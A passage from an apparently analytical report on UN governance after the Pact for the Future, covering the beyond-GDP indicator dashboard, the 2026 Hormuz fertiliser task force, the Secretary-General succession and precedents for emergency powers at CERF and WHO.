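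Some harmful things raise GDP, and many valuable things don't affect it. Former Icelandic and Scottish leaders Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026) point out in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* that GDP rises when people fell a forest or clean up an oil spill, but not when a parent looks after a child.

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. An island and an inland country both have a GDP of $10,000 per head. The islanders cut timber and catch fish faster than the stocks recover. About once every ten years, a storm destroys homes and roads worth $6,000 per head, or $600 a year on average. The inland country has neither problem, and its families do far more unpaid care for children and old people.

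| Dollars per head per year | Island | Inland country |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Forest and fish stocks used up | −900 | 0 |
| Average storm damage | −600 | 0 |
| Unpaid care, at a paid carer's wage | +500 | +2,000 |
| Total | 9,000 | 12,000 |

GDP shows none of the difference. A storm lowers it only while people can't work, and rebuilding raises it. But the bottom row is not simply a better GDP, because calculating it requires someone to put a price on a living forest and on an hour of a grandmother's time, and other prices would widen or close the gap.

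### Income per head and cheap loans

The UN debate over GDP is also about money, because income per head partly determines which poor countries qualify for concessional finance, meaning grants and loans on easier terms than the market offers. It is a criterion for the UN's list of least developed countries and for support from the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. In his 2023 UN policy brief, *Valuing what counts*, Guterres added that donors and lenders also rely on GDP when they decide on aid and debt relief.

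A lender that looked only at income would treat an island that has to rebuild every ten years the same as an inland country with the same income. Many island and middle-income countries complain that their incomes are too high to qualify for cheap loans, even though a single hurricane or drought could put them in serious trouble. A different measure might get some of them cheaper finance, which the Emergency Platform would not.

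Allocating aid by vulnerability as well as income would not necessarily increase the total. If donors gave the same amount as before, some very poor but less vulnerable countries could receive less. Developing countries have mostly avoided this point in public, perhaps because the G77 includes both countries that could gain and countries that could lose.

### What Guterres proposed

When states adopted the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015, they promised in target 17.19 to develop, by 2030, measures of progress that complement GDP. Guterres took this up in Our Common Agenda, devoting two paragraphs to what GDP misses, including unpaid care, inequality and damage to the environment. A committee of officials from across the UN system then wrote a technical report, on which he based his April 2023 brief.

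In the brief, the Secretary-General asked states for a political commitment to a framework, agreed by the time of the summit, that would aim at people's well-being, respect for the planet and less inequality. He also wanted an independent group of experts to propose a "value dashboard" of no more than 10 to 20 indicators by March 2024. His third request was for a large programme to strengthen national statistical offices, since GDP itself had spread only with heavy investment in training and data.

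A dashboard shows several figures side by side without combining them. Guterres opposed a single number, writing that "an indicator of everything would summarize too much and reveal too little". He wanted the technical work of selecting and checking the indicators to go through the UN Statistical Commission, where member states' chief statisticians set common standards.

The timetable was very tight, as the experts would have had less than a year and states would first have had to agree to appoint them. If the plan had worked, the Pact's negotiators would have had a finished list throughout the spring and summer of 2024.

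Guterres could presumably have appointed a dozen economists without asking for permission, just as he had set up the High-Level Advisory Board himself. But in a footnote to the brief he cited a 2019 count of 500 initiatives to go beyond GDP, and another one without government support would probably have made little difference.

### The two steps in the Pact

States did not create the expert group before the summit. In Action 53 of the adopted Pact, they asked the Secretary-General to appoint independent experts to recommend "a limited number of country-owned and universally applicable indicators". The request is almost identical to the one in Rev.4. The experts were to consult governments, take the Statistical Commission's work into account and build on the indicators for the Sustainable Development Goals. They were to report during the Assembly's eightieth session (September 2025 to September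 2026), and an intergovernmental process would follow.

States therefore accepted the expert group but changed most of the terms:

- They would "develop a framework" after the summit instead of agreeing on one there.
- The experts would report about two years later than Guterres had wanted.
- "A limited number" replaced his ceiling of 20 indicators.
- The action did not include his programme for statistical offices.

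The states did not define "country-owned". Governments have since used it to mean that each country compiles its own figures and adapts the list to its priorities. This is in tension with "universally applicable", because figures are harder to compare when every country adapts them. Because the sentence included both phrases, governments that wanted a common measure and governments that feared one could both accept it.

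The wording on finance was just as careful. In Rev.4, the new measures were to reflect progress "in the consideration of informing access to development finance", which did not commit any lender to using them.

This design let states postpone the difficult choices and keep control of them. They did not have to approve any indicator in 2024, and the experts' recommendations would not take effect without a further decision. The second step had no deadline and required governments only to consider the recommendations, so they could adopt the list, rewrite it or discuss it for years.

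However, Rev.3 had offered states much the same final say over the Emergency Platform's protocols, and this was not enough to save that proposal. Governments had been committed since 2015 to working on measures of progress, and many hoped to gain from the result. The protocols lacked this support and, unlike indicators, concerned the Secretary-General's role in a crisis.

### The experts and their 31 indicators

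Guterres appointed the group in May 2025, eight months after the summit. Its co-chairs were the economists Kaushik Basu, of Cornell University, and Nora Lustig, of Tulane University and El Colegio de México. The other twelve members included Joseph Stiglitz, who had led a commission on the same question in 2009, and Naila Kabeer, who studies gender and inequality. Members with official posts included Haishan Fu, the World Bank's chief statistician; Assem Algursan, who directs economic statistics at Saudi Arabia's statistical authority; and Mari Pangestu, a trade envoy of Indonesia's president.

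The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP published *Counting What Counts* in May 2026. The report defines progress as "equitable, inclusive, and sustainable well-being" and proposes a four-part dashboard.

| Part of the dashboard | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles (peace, human rights, respect for the planet) | 5 | Deaths in conflict; women's experience of violence by partners; greenhouse gas emissions |
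| Current well-being | 14 | Household income; healthy life expectancy; time spent on unpaid care; loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | The richest 1 per cent's share of wealth; women's hourly pay compared with men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Stock of buildings and machines; environmental assets; trust in other people |

Close to half of the 31 indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, and many countries already collect data for these. The total is still well above the 2023 ceiling. In October 2025, participants at a UN event where Lustig spoke were still expecting 15 to 20 indicators (United Nations, 2026).

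The dashboard would show part of the difference between the island and the inland country. The island's shrinking forests would be counted under environmental assets, once statisticians agree on how to measure these, and the inland families' work would be counted as time spent. None of the 31 indicators directly measures exposure to storms, so a lender would see the stock of buildings fall after a hurricane but no sign of the risk beforehand. The experts admit that resilience is "notoriously difficult to measure" and that this part of the dashboard needs more work.

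Governments can publish GDP every three months, while several of the experts' indicators currently lag by two to four years. On partner violence, the UN has data from nearly 80 per cent of countries, but only for 2018, so a finance minister preparing next year's budget would have good reason to keep using GDP.

The experts could not agree on a headline number to set beside GDP, and they describe two options. The first adjusts average household income for inequality, so that a country with an average of $6,000 and more inequality than a fixed reference level would score below $6,000. The second also makes deductions for problems such as poor health and a bad environment. In either case, somebody must decide how much inequality, or how many years of life, should be treated as equivalent to $1,000. No statistical method can settle that, because it depends on what people value.

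Lustig nevertheless told governments that a single measure alongside GDP would be a powerful summary "down the road". This departs from Guterres's brief. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed published reactions to the report and found that some argued only a composite index could compete with GDP, while others warned that one figure would defeat the purpose. The first group better explains why 500 earlier initiatives changed so little, but the second is right that a composite can hide as much as GDP does.

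The experts' recommendations go well beyond indicators. They want governments to set up national dashboards by 2027, and the UN to assess every country in an annual report starting that year. They also call for UN criteria to monitor countries' progress on peace, human rights and respect for the planet, and for international lenders to take the indicators into account. These proposals were likely to worry governments more than a list of statistics would.

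### Who wants what from the new measures

Governments explained their positions most fully on 7 May 2026, when the experts presented the report at the first consultation of the intergovernmental process. The governments had received the report only days before and were reacting to it, so their statements are not a record of why they accepted the 2024 wording. The United Nations has published an automatic transcript of the meeting.

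Middle-income countries spoke most directly about money. The Philippines, speaking for nineteen of them, said the initiative was valuable because it could inform access to finance, not only because it could improve data. The group wanted the new measures to fit the policies of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Jamaica and Armenia, speaking individually, made similar points.

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), which has 39 members, agreed that income had never captured its members' situation, but it preferred an existing UN measure, the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index. The index measures how exposed a country is to shocks and how well it can cope with them. Palau's delegate, speaking for the alliance, insisted that governments must not reopen or copy that work under another label. The index covers storms, which the dashboard largely leaves out, so the islands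 had little to gain from a competing measure and could lose by it. Every extra indicator would also burden their small statistical offices.

By 29 June the alliance had become more cautious. In its statement, AOSIS (2026) wanted governments to examine the report without endorsing it or turning its recommendations into institutions. It described the framework as a voluntary tool that countries might use.

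Canada, Australia and New Zealand, all donors, strongly supported the dashboard as a tool for national policy. They did not see its main purpose as informing decisions about concessional finance, because other indices already did that. This position, though politely worded, put them in serious disagreement with most of the developing countries that spoke about finance, which wanted the new measures to influence who gets it.

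The donors' view matters beyond their votes in the Assembly. The Assembly can adopt indicators, but it can't make the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund use them, and rich countries hold much of the voting power in both. In Rev.4, states had only invited lenders to consider the vulnerability index "as appropriate". According to IISD (2026), George Gray Molina of the UN Development Programme also had modest expectations of private lenders, saying at a UN event in July that new metrics would not reveal new capital markets.

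The EU supported the project and asked for a careful, unhurried plan. Its delegate said that the experts had proposed many new processes while the UN was short of money, and that governments should be clear about what the UN could and could not do.

The United States did not speak on 7 May. In its *Explanation of vote* on a group of disarmament resolutions in late 2025, however, it said that it "rejects all references to SDGs" (the Sustainable Development Goals) and dissociated itself from passages that mentioned the Pact. It is therefore unlikely to welcome a dashboard that was mandated by the Pact and takes nearly half its indicators from the Goals.

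Several other states feared that the new measures would be used to judge them. Russia's delegate said it was unacceptable to use indicators to sort states into good and bad. He objected to subjective measures because a country that scored poorly might lose access to finance, and he wanted GDP to remain the main indicator. China supported the process but preferred objective figures from official sources and opposed a single model for every country.

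Pakistan made the most detailed criticism. Its delegate asked why the experts had placed peace, human rights and respect for the planet above everything else. He said the indicators for these were too narrow, because deaths in conflict are a poor measure of peace. He also argued that environmental indicators should not hold back the countries that had contributed least to global emissions, and that if lenders were going to use the dashboard, governments needed to know how lenders would interpret and weigh the figures.

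These are reasonable questions, and Pakistan's last one applies to the supporters as well. A country that wants to use indicators to qualify for cheap loans has to accept that the same indicators could rule it out. The experts included violence against women and confidence in the civil service alongside poverty and clean water, so a government could score poorly on the first two and still badly need the money.

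### Objections to the Secretariat and to the indicators

Very little of this criticism concerned the Secretariat. UN staff supported the group, and the experts thanked them for contributing to many drafts of the report. UNCTAD describes itself as part of the group's co-secretariat. On 7 May, no delegate complained about this involvement.

Many delegates, including those speaking for the G77, China, Indonesia, Kenya and the middle-income countries, insisted that member states must drive the process from then on. The Pact had already given member states the decision, and Guterres accepted this at the same meeting, telling governments that the next step was theirs. Russia wanted line-by-line negotiations, as it had for the Pact.

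States came closest to objecting to UN authority over the experts' institutional proposals, such as the annual report on every country. The islands' warning against early mandates covers these proposals, but the worries they stated were duplication, cost and the effects on poorer countries. Even Russia's fear of being classed among the bad states is mainly about what others might do with a score, whoever compiles it.

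States disagreed about which of their own forums should handle the dashboard, the Statistical Commission or the General Assembly, so the usual contest between states and the Secretariat explains little here. Canada, Australia and New Zealand wanted the Commission to take over the dashboard, and said that renegotiating the indicators in the Assembly was unlikely to be fruitful. Mexico, Colombia and Britain also wanted the Commission to have a large part, while the island states thought its role needed more discussion. Statisticians in the Commission would argue about definitions and data, whereas diplomats in the Assembly could trade one indicator for another, and a country with few statisticians would have the same vote there as any other.

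### June to December 2026

The experts answered governments' questions on 22 June. The Group of 77 said that its members were still studying the report. It asked how the new measures would support efforts to end poverty and sustain economic growth, what help statistical offices would get so that the indicators did not overload them, and what part the measures could play in access to concessional finance and technical cooperation.

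None of the questions concerned the Secretariat's powers. The first reflects an old worry that rich countries, which have already grown, will tell poorer ones that growth matters less. A week later, on 29 June, the Group of 77 turned the third question into a position, saying that states should establish the measures "in order to inform access to concessional finance". This was much firmer wording than in Rev.4.

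The process had a shaky start. In April, according to the United Nations, the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Spain and Guyana to lead it. Its structure was still "fully open", in the United Nations University's words, when it began in May. By the end of June Guyana had withdrawn. Neither the G77 nor the small island states gave a reason for the withdrawal in their statements, but both wanted a quick replacement, and the island states asked for one from a developing country. Spain continued alone through the summer.

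On 10 July Spain invited governments and others to contribute to an elements paper, a list of points that a later text might cover. More than 160 submissions arrived by 26 August, and the paper went to member states on 4 September. According to the United Nations summary, the paper favours a small set of comparable indicators with room for national additions. States would keep political control, and national statistical offices would do the technical work alongside policymakers. The measures could "over time" help inform decisions about development finance. Contributors remained split over whether to have no headline number, one or a few.

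Some countries are not waiting for the outcome. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data, and Britain already tracks 59 measures of well-being. In October, UN agencies held information sessions for other governments that want to try the approach. National dashboards are probably the quickest way for the work to have some effect, since a country can publish one without anyone else's agreement, but they do not help small island states get cheaper loans.

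On 10 November the UN announced that the process was resuming under Spain and Malaysia, with detailed discussions to be followed by negotiations on an Assembly resolution. States had still not adopted any indicator. Canada, Australia and New Zealand want to finish before the 2027 summit on the Sustainable Development Goals, while Pakistan and Russia have warned against haste. Guterres will leave office before the negotiations end, but his departure threatens this work less than the Futures Lab, because the Assembly mandated the work.

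## October 2024 to December 2026: the UN's work on global shocks after the Pact

The Pact left Guterres with one task on global shocks, to consider better ways of responding to them. His executive office began this work in 2025. In 2026 a war nearly stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf. Guterres responded largely as he had in 2022, by setting up a group on his own authority.

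### A task team and a short paper

Member states met on 26 March 2025 for the first of three discussions on carrying out the Pact, according to the United Nations. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Informal Interactive Dialogue*, Guterres told them he was chairing a steering committee of senior officials, with six working groups under it. He said he had also created task teams on future generations and on measures beyond GDP, but he did not mention global shocks.

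The Secretary-General's executive office set up an internal task team on global shocks in spring 2025. A United Nations page that tracks the work lists the team, due by 30 April, and a short "elements paper", due by 30 June, as completed. The paper was to map existing mechanisms, define the main concepts and plan how to involve member states.

The map is probably the most useful of these, because a list of who does what in a cyberattack or a satellite failure would help settle the argument over whether an Emergency Platform would duplicate existing work. Why the team needed definitions is less clear, since states had agreed on a definition of a complex global shock nine months earlier. The officials may have wanted something more precise, because the Pact's definition contains no thresholds.

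Consultations with states were to follow in the last quarter of 2025. The tracking page still describes them as a future step and lists nothing after the June paper, so it doesn't show whether they took place or what governments said. The request on shocks had no deadline, so a busy official could put it off without breaking any promise to states. The work on GDP did have a deadline, and its report was produced on time.

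### The Strait of Hormuz task force

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the world's energy supplies normally pass through the strait. According to Wongcha-um and Ghoshal (2026), in *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*, so do roughly a third of traded urea, the most widely used fertiliser, and nearly half of the sulphur shipped by sea, which fertiliser makers need. In one week in July, about five ships a day got through, compared with nearly 130 before the war.

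The war was a good test of what the UN would do without an Emergency Platform. Under the Pact, it did not itself count as a complex global shock, but its effects on energy, food and shipping very likely did. The World Food Programme estimated that almost 45 million people could fall into acute food insecurity.

Guterres announced a task force on 27 March, 27 days after the attack, compared with 18 days in 2022. His spokesman, Dujarric (2026), said in *Note to Correspondents* that the Secretary-General had established it. Dujarric cited no resolution of the Assembly or the Security Council and did not mention the Pact. He promised "full respect for national sovereignty" and close consultation with the states concerned, much like the safeguards that the Pact's drafters had kept adding to the Platform.

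Jorge Moreira da Silva leads the group. He heads UNOPS, the UN projects office through which the Futures Lab's central team works. The other members at the start were UNCTAD, the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, and the International Chamber of Commerce, a business association. The chamber says its role in the group builds on its part in the 2022 deal that let Ukraine export grain across the Black Sea. Governments had disagreed about letting companies into an Emergency Platform, but Guterres did not have to ask them before giving the chamber one of the four places in this group.

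The group had a much narrower job than the 2022 crisis group, which had covered food, energy and finance. It was to design a way for ships carrying fertiliser and its raw materials to pass safely through the strait. Under the plan, shipping companies would register their vessels with the UN, which would verify the cargoes, monitor the voyages and report on them. An office in Oman would handle "deconfliction", which means telling each side's armed forces about a ship's movements so that they don't attack it by mistake.

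UN staff had earlier operations to copy. Dujarric named the Black Sea deal and two schemes for checking goods bound for Yemen and Gaza. On 16 April, less than three weeks after the announcement, *UN looks for a short-term solution for moving fertilizer* (Kelemen, 2026) reported that Moreira da Silva was offering to have monitors in place within seven days. The earlier operations help explain why the offer could be so quick. A supporter of the Platform could reply that the UN was lucky to face this kind of crisis. It had inspected ships before, but it has no comparable experience of restoring payment systems after a cyberattack.

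### Waiting for Iran and the United States

Iran's first response was encouraging. On the day of the announcement, its ambassador in Geneva, Ali Bahreini, said his government had accepted a UN request to let humanitarian aid and agricultural shipments through, according to Arab News' *Iran says it will ‘facilitate and expedite’ humanitarian aid* (2026). Moreira da Silva then spent two weeks meeting with the relevant governments in New York.

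On 13 April, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters, the United States said it would begin blockading Iranian ports that day, after peace talks failed. A White House spokeswoman told Kelemen that the blockade was working and that the strait should open soon, but she did not comment on the UN's plan. Neither government's response questioned Guterres's right to set up the group.

By late July, Moreira da Silva, in *It is time for a confidence-building Operational Mechanism*, was reporting "overwhelming support" from member states after four months of consultations, above all from the most vulnerable countries. He was promoting his own plan, so his account is not neutral, but it is plausible, since poor countries that import fertiliser had a lot to gain and nothing to give up. He added that the system could start as soon as all the parties to the conflict and the countries of the region wanted it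 to.

Guterres was even plainer about this at a press appearance outside the Security Council on 24 August (*António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on Upholding Navigational Rights and Freedoms*). He said the plan would not authorise anyone's passage or change any state's rights, and could go ahead only if all the countries in the conflict agreed. When a reporter asked whether the UN would need permission from Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who claimed to control the strait, he answered that ships should be free to pass in any case, but that the plan needed "the sovereign agreement of the states involved". Dujarric told Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the same day that the plan was not a "peace-enforcing mechanism".

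By the middle of November, Iran and the United States still had not agreed to let fertiliser shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. At the climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, Moreira da Silva said that five fertiliser ships a day would be enough and that the UN could start within seven to ten days, according to AFP's *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz*. He wanted both countries to allow this at once, without waiting for a full peace agreement. A month earlier he had told Reuters that farmers would miss the planting season unless the two governments settled the matter within weeks.

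Some relief supplies got through without the plan. American forces enforcing the blockade reported that by late August they had turned back 71 commercial vessels and let through more than 40 that were supporting humanitarian aid. But the International Food Policy Research Institute, a research centre in Washington, found in September that commercial fertiliser shipments out of the Gulf were still largely halted.

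A standing authority would have made little difference to this delay. At best, it might have saved most of the 27 days before the announcement, if Guterres had been ready to act on the first day of the war. The next seven months or so of delay came from waiting for two governments, one of them a permanent member of the Security Council, and an Emergency Platform would have had no power over either.

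The stronger argument for a Platform is that the task force was too narrow. In August, Guterres described a wider crisis in which attacks on shipping near Iran, in the Red Sea and in the Black Sea were compounding one another. Oil cost about 36 per cent more than before the war, and container rates were 84 per cent higher than a year earlier. Moreira da Silva had heard from Sudan's finance minister that food prices there had doubled in six months, and in Nepal that farmers could no longer afford fertiliser. Safe passage would lower prices only gradually, and these countries also needed money. None of the four organisations on the task force was a lender, whereas under the 2023 design the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund would have been expected to take part and report on what they were doing.

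Guterres could have invited the lenders without a standing authority, as he did in 2022, so the lack of one does not explain the narrow remit. He may have judged that Iran and the United States were more likely to accept a small, temporary scheme for one product. The plan allows other goods to be added later.

### Less money and a more hostile United States

The UN had less money when it dealt with Hormuz than when it negotiated the Pact. In March 2025, Guterres told states that funding for people in desperate need was "being drastically cut". That June, the Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2025* (2025) described an "extreme liquidity crisis" at international institutions, meaning that they were short of cash to pay their bills. The UN is short of cash mostly because governments pay their dues late or not at all. In January 2026, Guterres told them that they had ended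 2025 owing a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget.

In March 2025 the Secretary-General also started a reform programme called UN80, named after the organisation's eightieth anniversary. Officials were to look for savings in how the UN works, review how it carries out the many tasks that states have given it, and consider changes to its structure.

UN80 could hinder or help the UN's work on global shocks. Agencies that are cutting posts have fewer experts to lend to a Platform, and a new Secretary-General who revived the idea would probably have to ask for money, which Guterres had avoided. But merging departments or sharing services might make it easier for the UN to respond to a crisis as one organisation, which is roughly what the Pact asked Guterres to consider. He presented UN80 as a way to help carry out the Pact, but did not say how it would affect crisis response.

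American policy has changed even more since the United States welcomed the protocols in May 2024. President Donald Trump ordered the country out of WHO on the day he returned to office in January 2025. A year later he ordered its withdrawal from 66 other international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. If states negotiated the protocols again under this administration, the United States would more likely oppose them than support them.

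### The choice of a new Secretary-General

Whoever succeeds Guterres on 1 January 2027 will take over the unfinished work on global shocks, because the Secretary-General's executive office leads it. A candidate needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes, and no veto, to win its recommendation.

In September 2025, the General Assembly set out the procedure for choosing the next Secretary-General. Governments nominate candidates, who publish a statement of their plans and answer questions in webcast meetings (UN, *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*, there were seven candidates by 21 September 2026, four of them women, and an informal custom of rotating the post between regions favoured Latin America and the Caribbean.

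Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the front-runner for Secretary-General, knows the subject of global shocks unusually well, having run the task team of the 2022 crisis group as head of UNCTAD. She led the Security Council's sixth informal vote on 16 October, but two permanent members opposed her (Massoud, 2026, *Grynspan stays ahead in sixth UN Secretary General vote*). A month later, the world was "still waiting" for a new Secretary-General (Kossaify, 2026, *Why the world is still waiting for its next UN secretary-general*). Grynspan came first again in the tenth vote, reported on 1 December, with eleven votes in favour and four against (Enikos, 2026, *ΟΗΕ*). Lana Nusseibeh and Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett tied for second.

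Eleven votes would be enough if none of the other four Council members were permanent. Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* that the Charter does not specify what happens if the Council fails to agree.

This selection process gives candidates a reason to be careful about crisis powers. CIVICUS (2026), an international alliance of civil society groups, found that candidates were playing down human rights so that powerful states would not block them. Promising to revive the Emergency Platform would carry a similar risk and win few votes. Once in office, the winner would have more freedom and could convene a group on the next crisis, as Guterres has done twice.

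The states agreed in the Pact that heads of state and government would review its implementation at the start of the Assembly's eighty-third session, in September 2028, which is their one fixed occasion to return to the subject. Governments that regret losing the protocols could ask for them again then, citing the long wait over Hormuz as recent evidence. Their opponents could use the same evidence to argue that Guterres had the authority he needed to set up the group, and that it was the belligerents who held up the fertiliser.

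## Emergency powers that states have given to international bodies since 1991

Governments had given standing emergency powers to two other international officials before they refused Guterres a standing authority to convene an Emergency Platform. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator can commit tens of millions of dollars to a crisis without asking member states. The Director-General of WHO can declare an international health emergency even if the country where it began objects. Governments widened the Director-General's power on 1 June 2024, between the May draft of the Pact, which still included the request to convene platforms, and the July draft, which dropped it.

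States therefore do not refuse such powers on principle. It is harder to explain why they accepted these and not the Platform.

### The Emergency Relief Coordinator, 1991

Until 1991 the UN had a Disaster Relief Coordinator. According to OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, the coordinator's mandate did not cover complex emergencies, in which war or the collapse of a government causes much of the suffering. In the spring of 1991, after the Gulf War, more than a million Iraqi Kurds fled towards Turkey and Iran, and governments criticised the UN agencies for a slow and disjointed response.

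In December 1991 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 46/182, *Strengthening of the coordination of humanitarian emergency assistance of the United Nations*, without a vote. Much of it resembles what Guterres proposed thirty years later. States wanted a senior official to coordinate relief, a central register of specialists whom the UN could call on at short notice, and special rules for spending money and hiring staff quickly. A standing committee of the agencies would meet "as soon as possible" in an emergency, and the Secretary-General would issue a joint appeal for funds within a week. States also wrote that the Secretary-General's leadership role "is critical and must be strengthened".

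The Coordinator can act when an earthquake strikes or a war begins without a new decision from the Assembly. The resolution sets no numerical threshold and requires only that the emergency need a coordinated response.

States accepted this mainly because of the guiding principles. Relief "should be provided with the consent of the affected country", and that country has the primary role in starting, organising and coordinating it. The Coordinator processes requests from governments and negotiates access for aid workers by obtaining the consent of all parties. Many developing countries had insisted on such language because Western troops had just entered northern Iraq to protect relief work without Baghdad's agreement. The drafters left a little room for exceptions by writing "country" instead of "government" and by asking for an appeal only "in principle". Somalia, for example, had no functioning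 government at the time.

The agencies got protection too, since the Coordinator must work "in full respect of their mandates".

### Money without a vote, 2005

Resolution 46/182 also created a $50 million fund that agencies could borrow from while they waited for donations. Loans are much less useful in a crisis that donors ignore, because agencies may not receive the donations they need to repay them. In December 2005 the Assembly added grants of up to $450 million a year and renamed the fund the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). The Assembly made these changes by consensus, according to OCHA's *Under-Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly's Adoption of New Central Emergency Response Fund* (2005).

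The Coordinator decides who gets the money. Under the United Nations' *Establishment and operation of the Central Emergency Response Fund* (2010), the senior UN official in a country normally sends a request that lists the agencies' projects and costs. The Coordinator approves the projects that qualify as life-saving, exchanges letters with each agency and has the money released. A single sudden crisis can normally receive up to $30 million, fifteen times what Ban Ki-moon committed on his own authority for the Ebola mission.

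In exceptional circumstances the Coordinator can commit money before any request arrives. If a crisis crosses borders, an agency can apply directly instead of waiting for officials in each country. The fund consults the affected state on priorities only "as appropriate", so the state's consent matters much less for the Coordinator's funding decisions than for relief workers' entry into the country. Agencies must use a rapid grant within six months.

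States oversee the fund's grants after they are made, but no government can stop a particular grant by voting against it. The Secretary-General reports to the Assembly, an advisory group of up to 18 independent experts examines the fund's performance, and the Coordinator can suspend payments to an agency that misuses a grant.

The fund also has something close to an automatic trigger. In some countries, its managers have agreed with agencies and governments on which forecast will release money, how much it will release, and how the agencies will use it. In July 2020, for instance, a forecast of severe flooding in Bangladesh released about $5 million before the water peaked. CERF's *Climate Action Account* (2026) reports that the fund committed $133.2 million to 24 such plans in 20 countries in 2025, and that it responded to climate-related disasters within a day on average.

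Governments have been more willing to grant authority than money. In 2016 they endorsed a target of $1 billion a year for the fund, but CERF (2025) expected only about $400 million in 2025, its lowest income in a decade. In December 2025, 40 donors announced just over $300 million for 2026 (CERF, 2025, press release). allAfrica's *UN Releases $160 Million to Save Lives in 12 Underfunded Humanitarian Crises* (2026) reported that the fund had allocated $483 million by 2 October 2026. Contributions are voluntary, so a government that dislikes the Coordinator's choices can give less the next year, which probably makes the power easier to accept.

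### The power to declare a health emergency, 2005

In 2003 a new respiratory disease, SARS, spread from China to more than two dozen countries. WHO warned travellers against visiting several affected places, including Toronto, though no international rule gave it the authority to do so, and Canada protested. Two years later WHO's member states, meeting as the World Health Assembly, adopted revised International Health Regulations that wrote the power to issue such warnings into law, with conditions, rather than taking it away.

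The binding International Health Regulations require a government to tell WHO about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO may also use reports from other sources, such as journalists or doctors, and ask the government to verify them. An event counts as an international emergency if it is extraordinary, threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

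Before declaring an emergency, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) consults the country concerned. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General asks a committee of experts for advice and then decides. The committee cannot block a declaration. In July 2022 most of its members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox, a viral disease, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway. WHO had declared eight such emergencies by the end of 2024.

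This is very close to the discretion that Guterres wanted. The affected government can delay a declaration by two days but cannot veto it, even though the country can lose a great deal of trade and tourism as a result.

A declaration has modest legal effects. The Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which may cover matters such as screening travellers or tracing contacts. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines these as "non-binding advice". They expire after three months. The Director-General can renew them for up to three months at a time, but not beyond the second annual Health Assembly after the declaration. WHO sends experts into a country only if its government asks for them or accepts an offer, but it can tell other governments what it knows about an outbreak even when the country concerned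 has refused help.

No money follows automatically. WHO has a small fund for the first days of an emergency. In 2025 the fund released nearly $30 million for 24 emergencies, according to WHO's *Contingency fund for emergencies*, but took in only $10.6 million.

### More powers and more denials, 2024 and 2025

The June 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It covers a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, and that needs a rapid response from all parts of government. The WHO Director-General can declare one before the spread, overload or disruption occurs if the risk of each is high.

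This definition is much like the Pact's definition of a complex global shock, since both involve many countries and damage well beyond one sector. So in the same year that states rejected a general trigger, they accepted one for crises that cross sectors, provided a disease causes them, and agreed in advance who decides whether the trigger has been met.

The new level brings few new powers. Recommendations remain non-binding, although some governments had proposed deleting the word "non-binding". The Director-General must assess the need for medicines and vaccines in any health emergency and help countries get them. Governments promise to support this work, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources". They also changed "may" to "should" in the rule on WHO sharing information about a serious outbreak when the affected country refuses help.

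WHO notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024, three days before the Assembly adopted the Pact. Most countries then had ten months to reject them, and the amendments took effect a year after the notification for any government that did not respond. This procedure makes it easier to introduce new powers, because a government has to act to avoid them. A government that opposed the Platform in the Pact negotiations also had to act, but its objection could remove the proposal for every country.

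The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. objected that the amendments would give WHO too much influence over American health policy, and their departments warned that it could order lockdowns and travel restrictions. The warning is legally wrong, since WHO can only advise. The worry about influence is more reasonable, because a government that ignores WHO's advice in a pandemic will have to defend that choice at home. But the previous administration had helped negotiate the amendments, so the rejection was one administration's policy rather than a settled American view.

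The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a separate and legally binding treaty, on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it, and 11 abstained, including Russia, Iran, Italy and Poland. One clause gives WHO no authority to "direct, order, alter or prescribe national laws or policies", according to a WHO description quoted by Gript, an Irish news site. The clause also bars WHO from ordering countries to impose lockdowns or vaccination.

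The clause changes little in law, since WHO did not have these powers before. Its purpose was political. For three years, governments had faced claims at home that the treaty would give WHO control of their health policy, and they wanted an answer they could quote. The Emergency Platform's drafters offered similar assurances in 2024, but the proposal still failed.

The treaty is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them.

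The resolution that adopted the Pandemic Agreement, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), assigned follow-up work to a group open to all states, with one officer from each of WHO's six regions. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that in November 2026 governments were aiming to finish the annex by May 2027.

### A panel that assesses and a platform that insures

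In August 2025 the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which states had promised in the Pact's digital annex. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and review research on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI. Their yearly report must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. If they concluded that an AI system was about to cause a disaster, they could warn governments, but nobody would be obliged to meet, pay or act.

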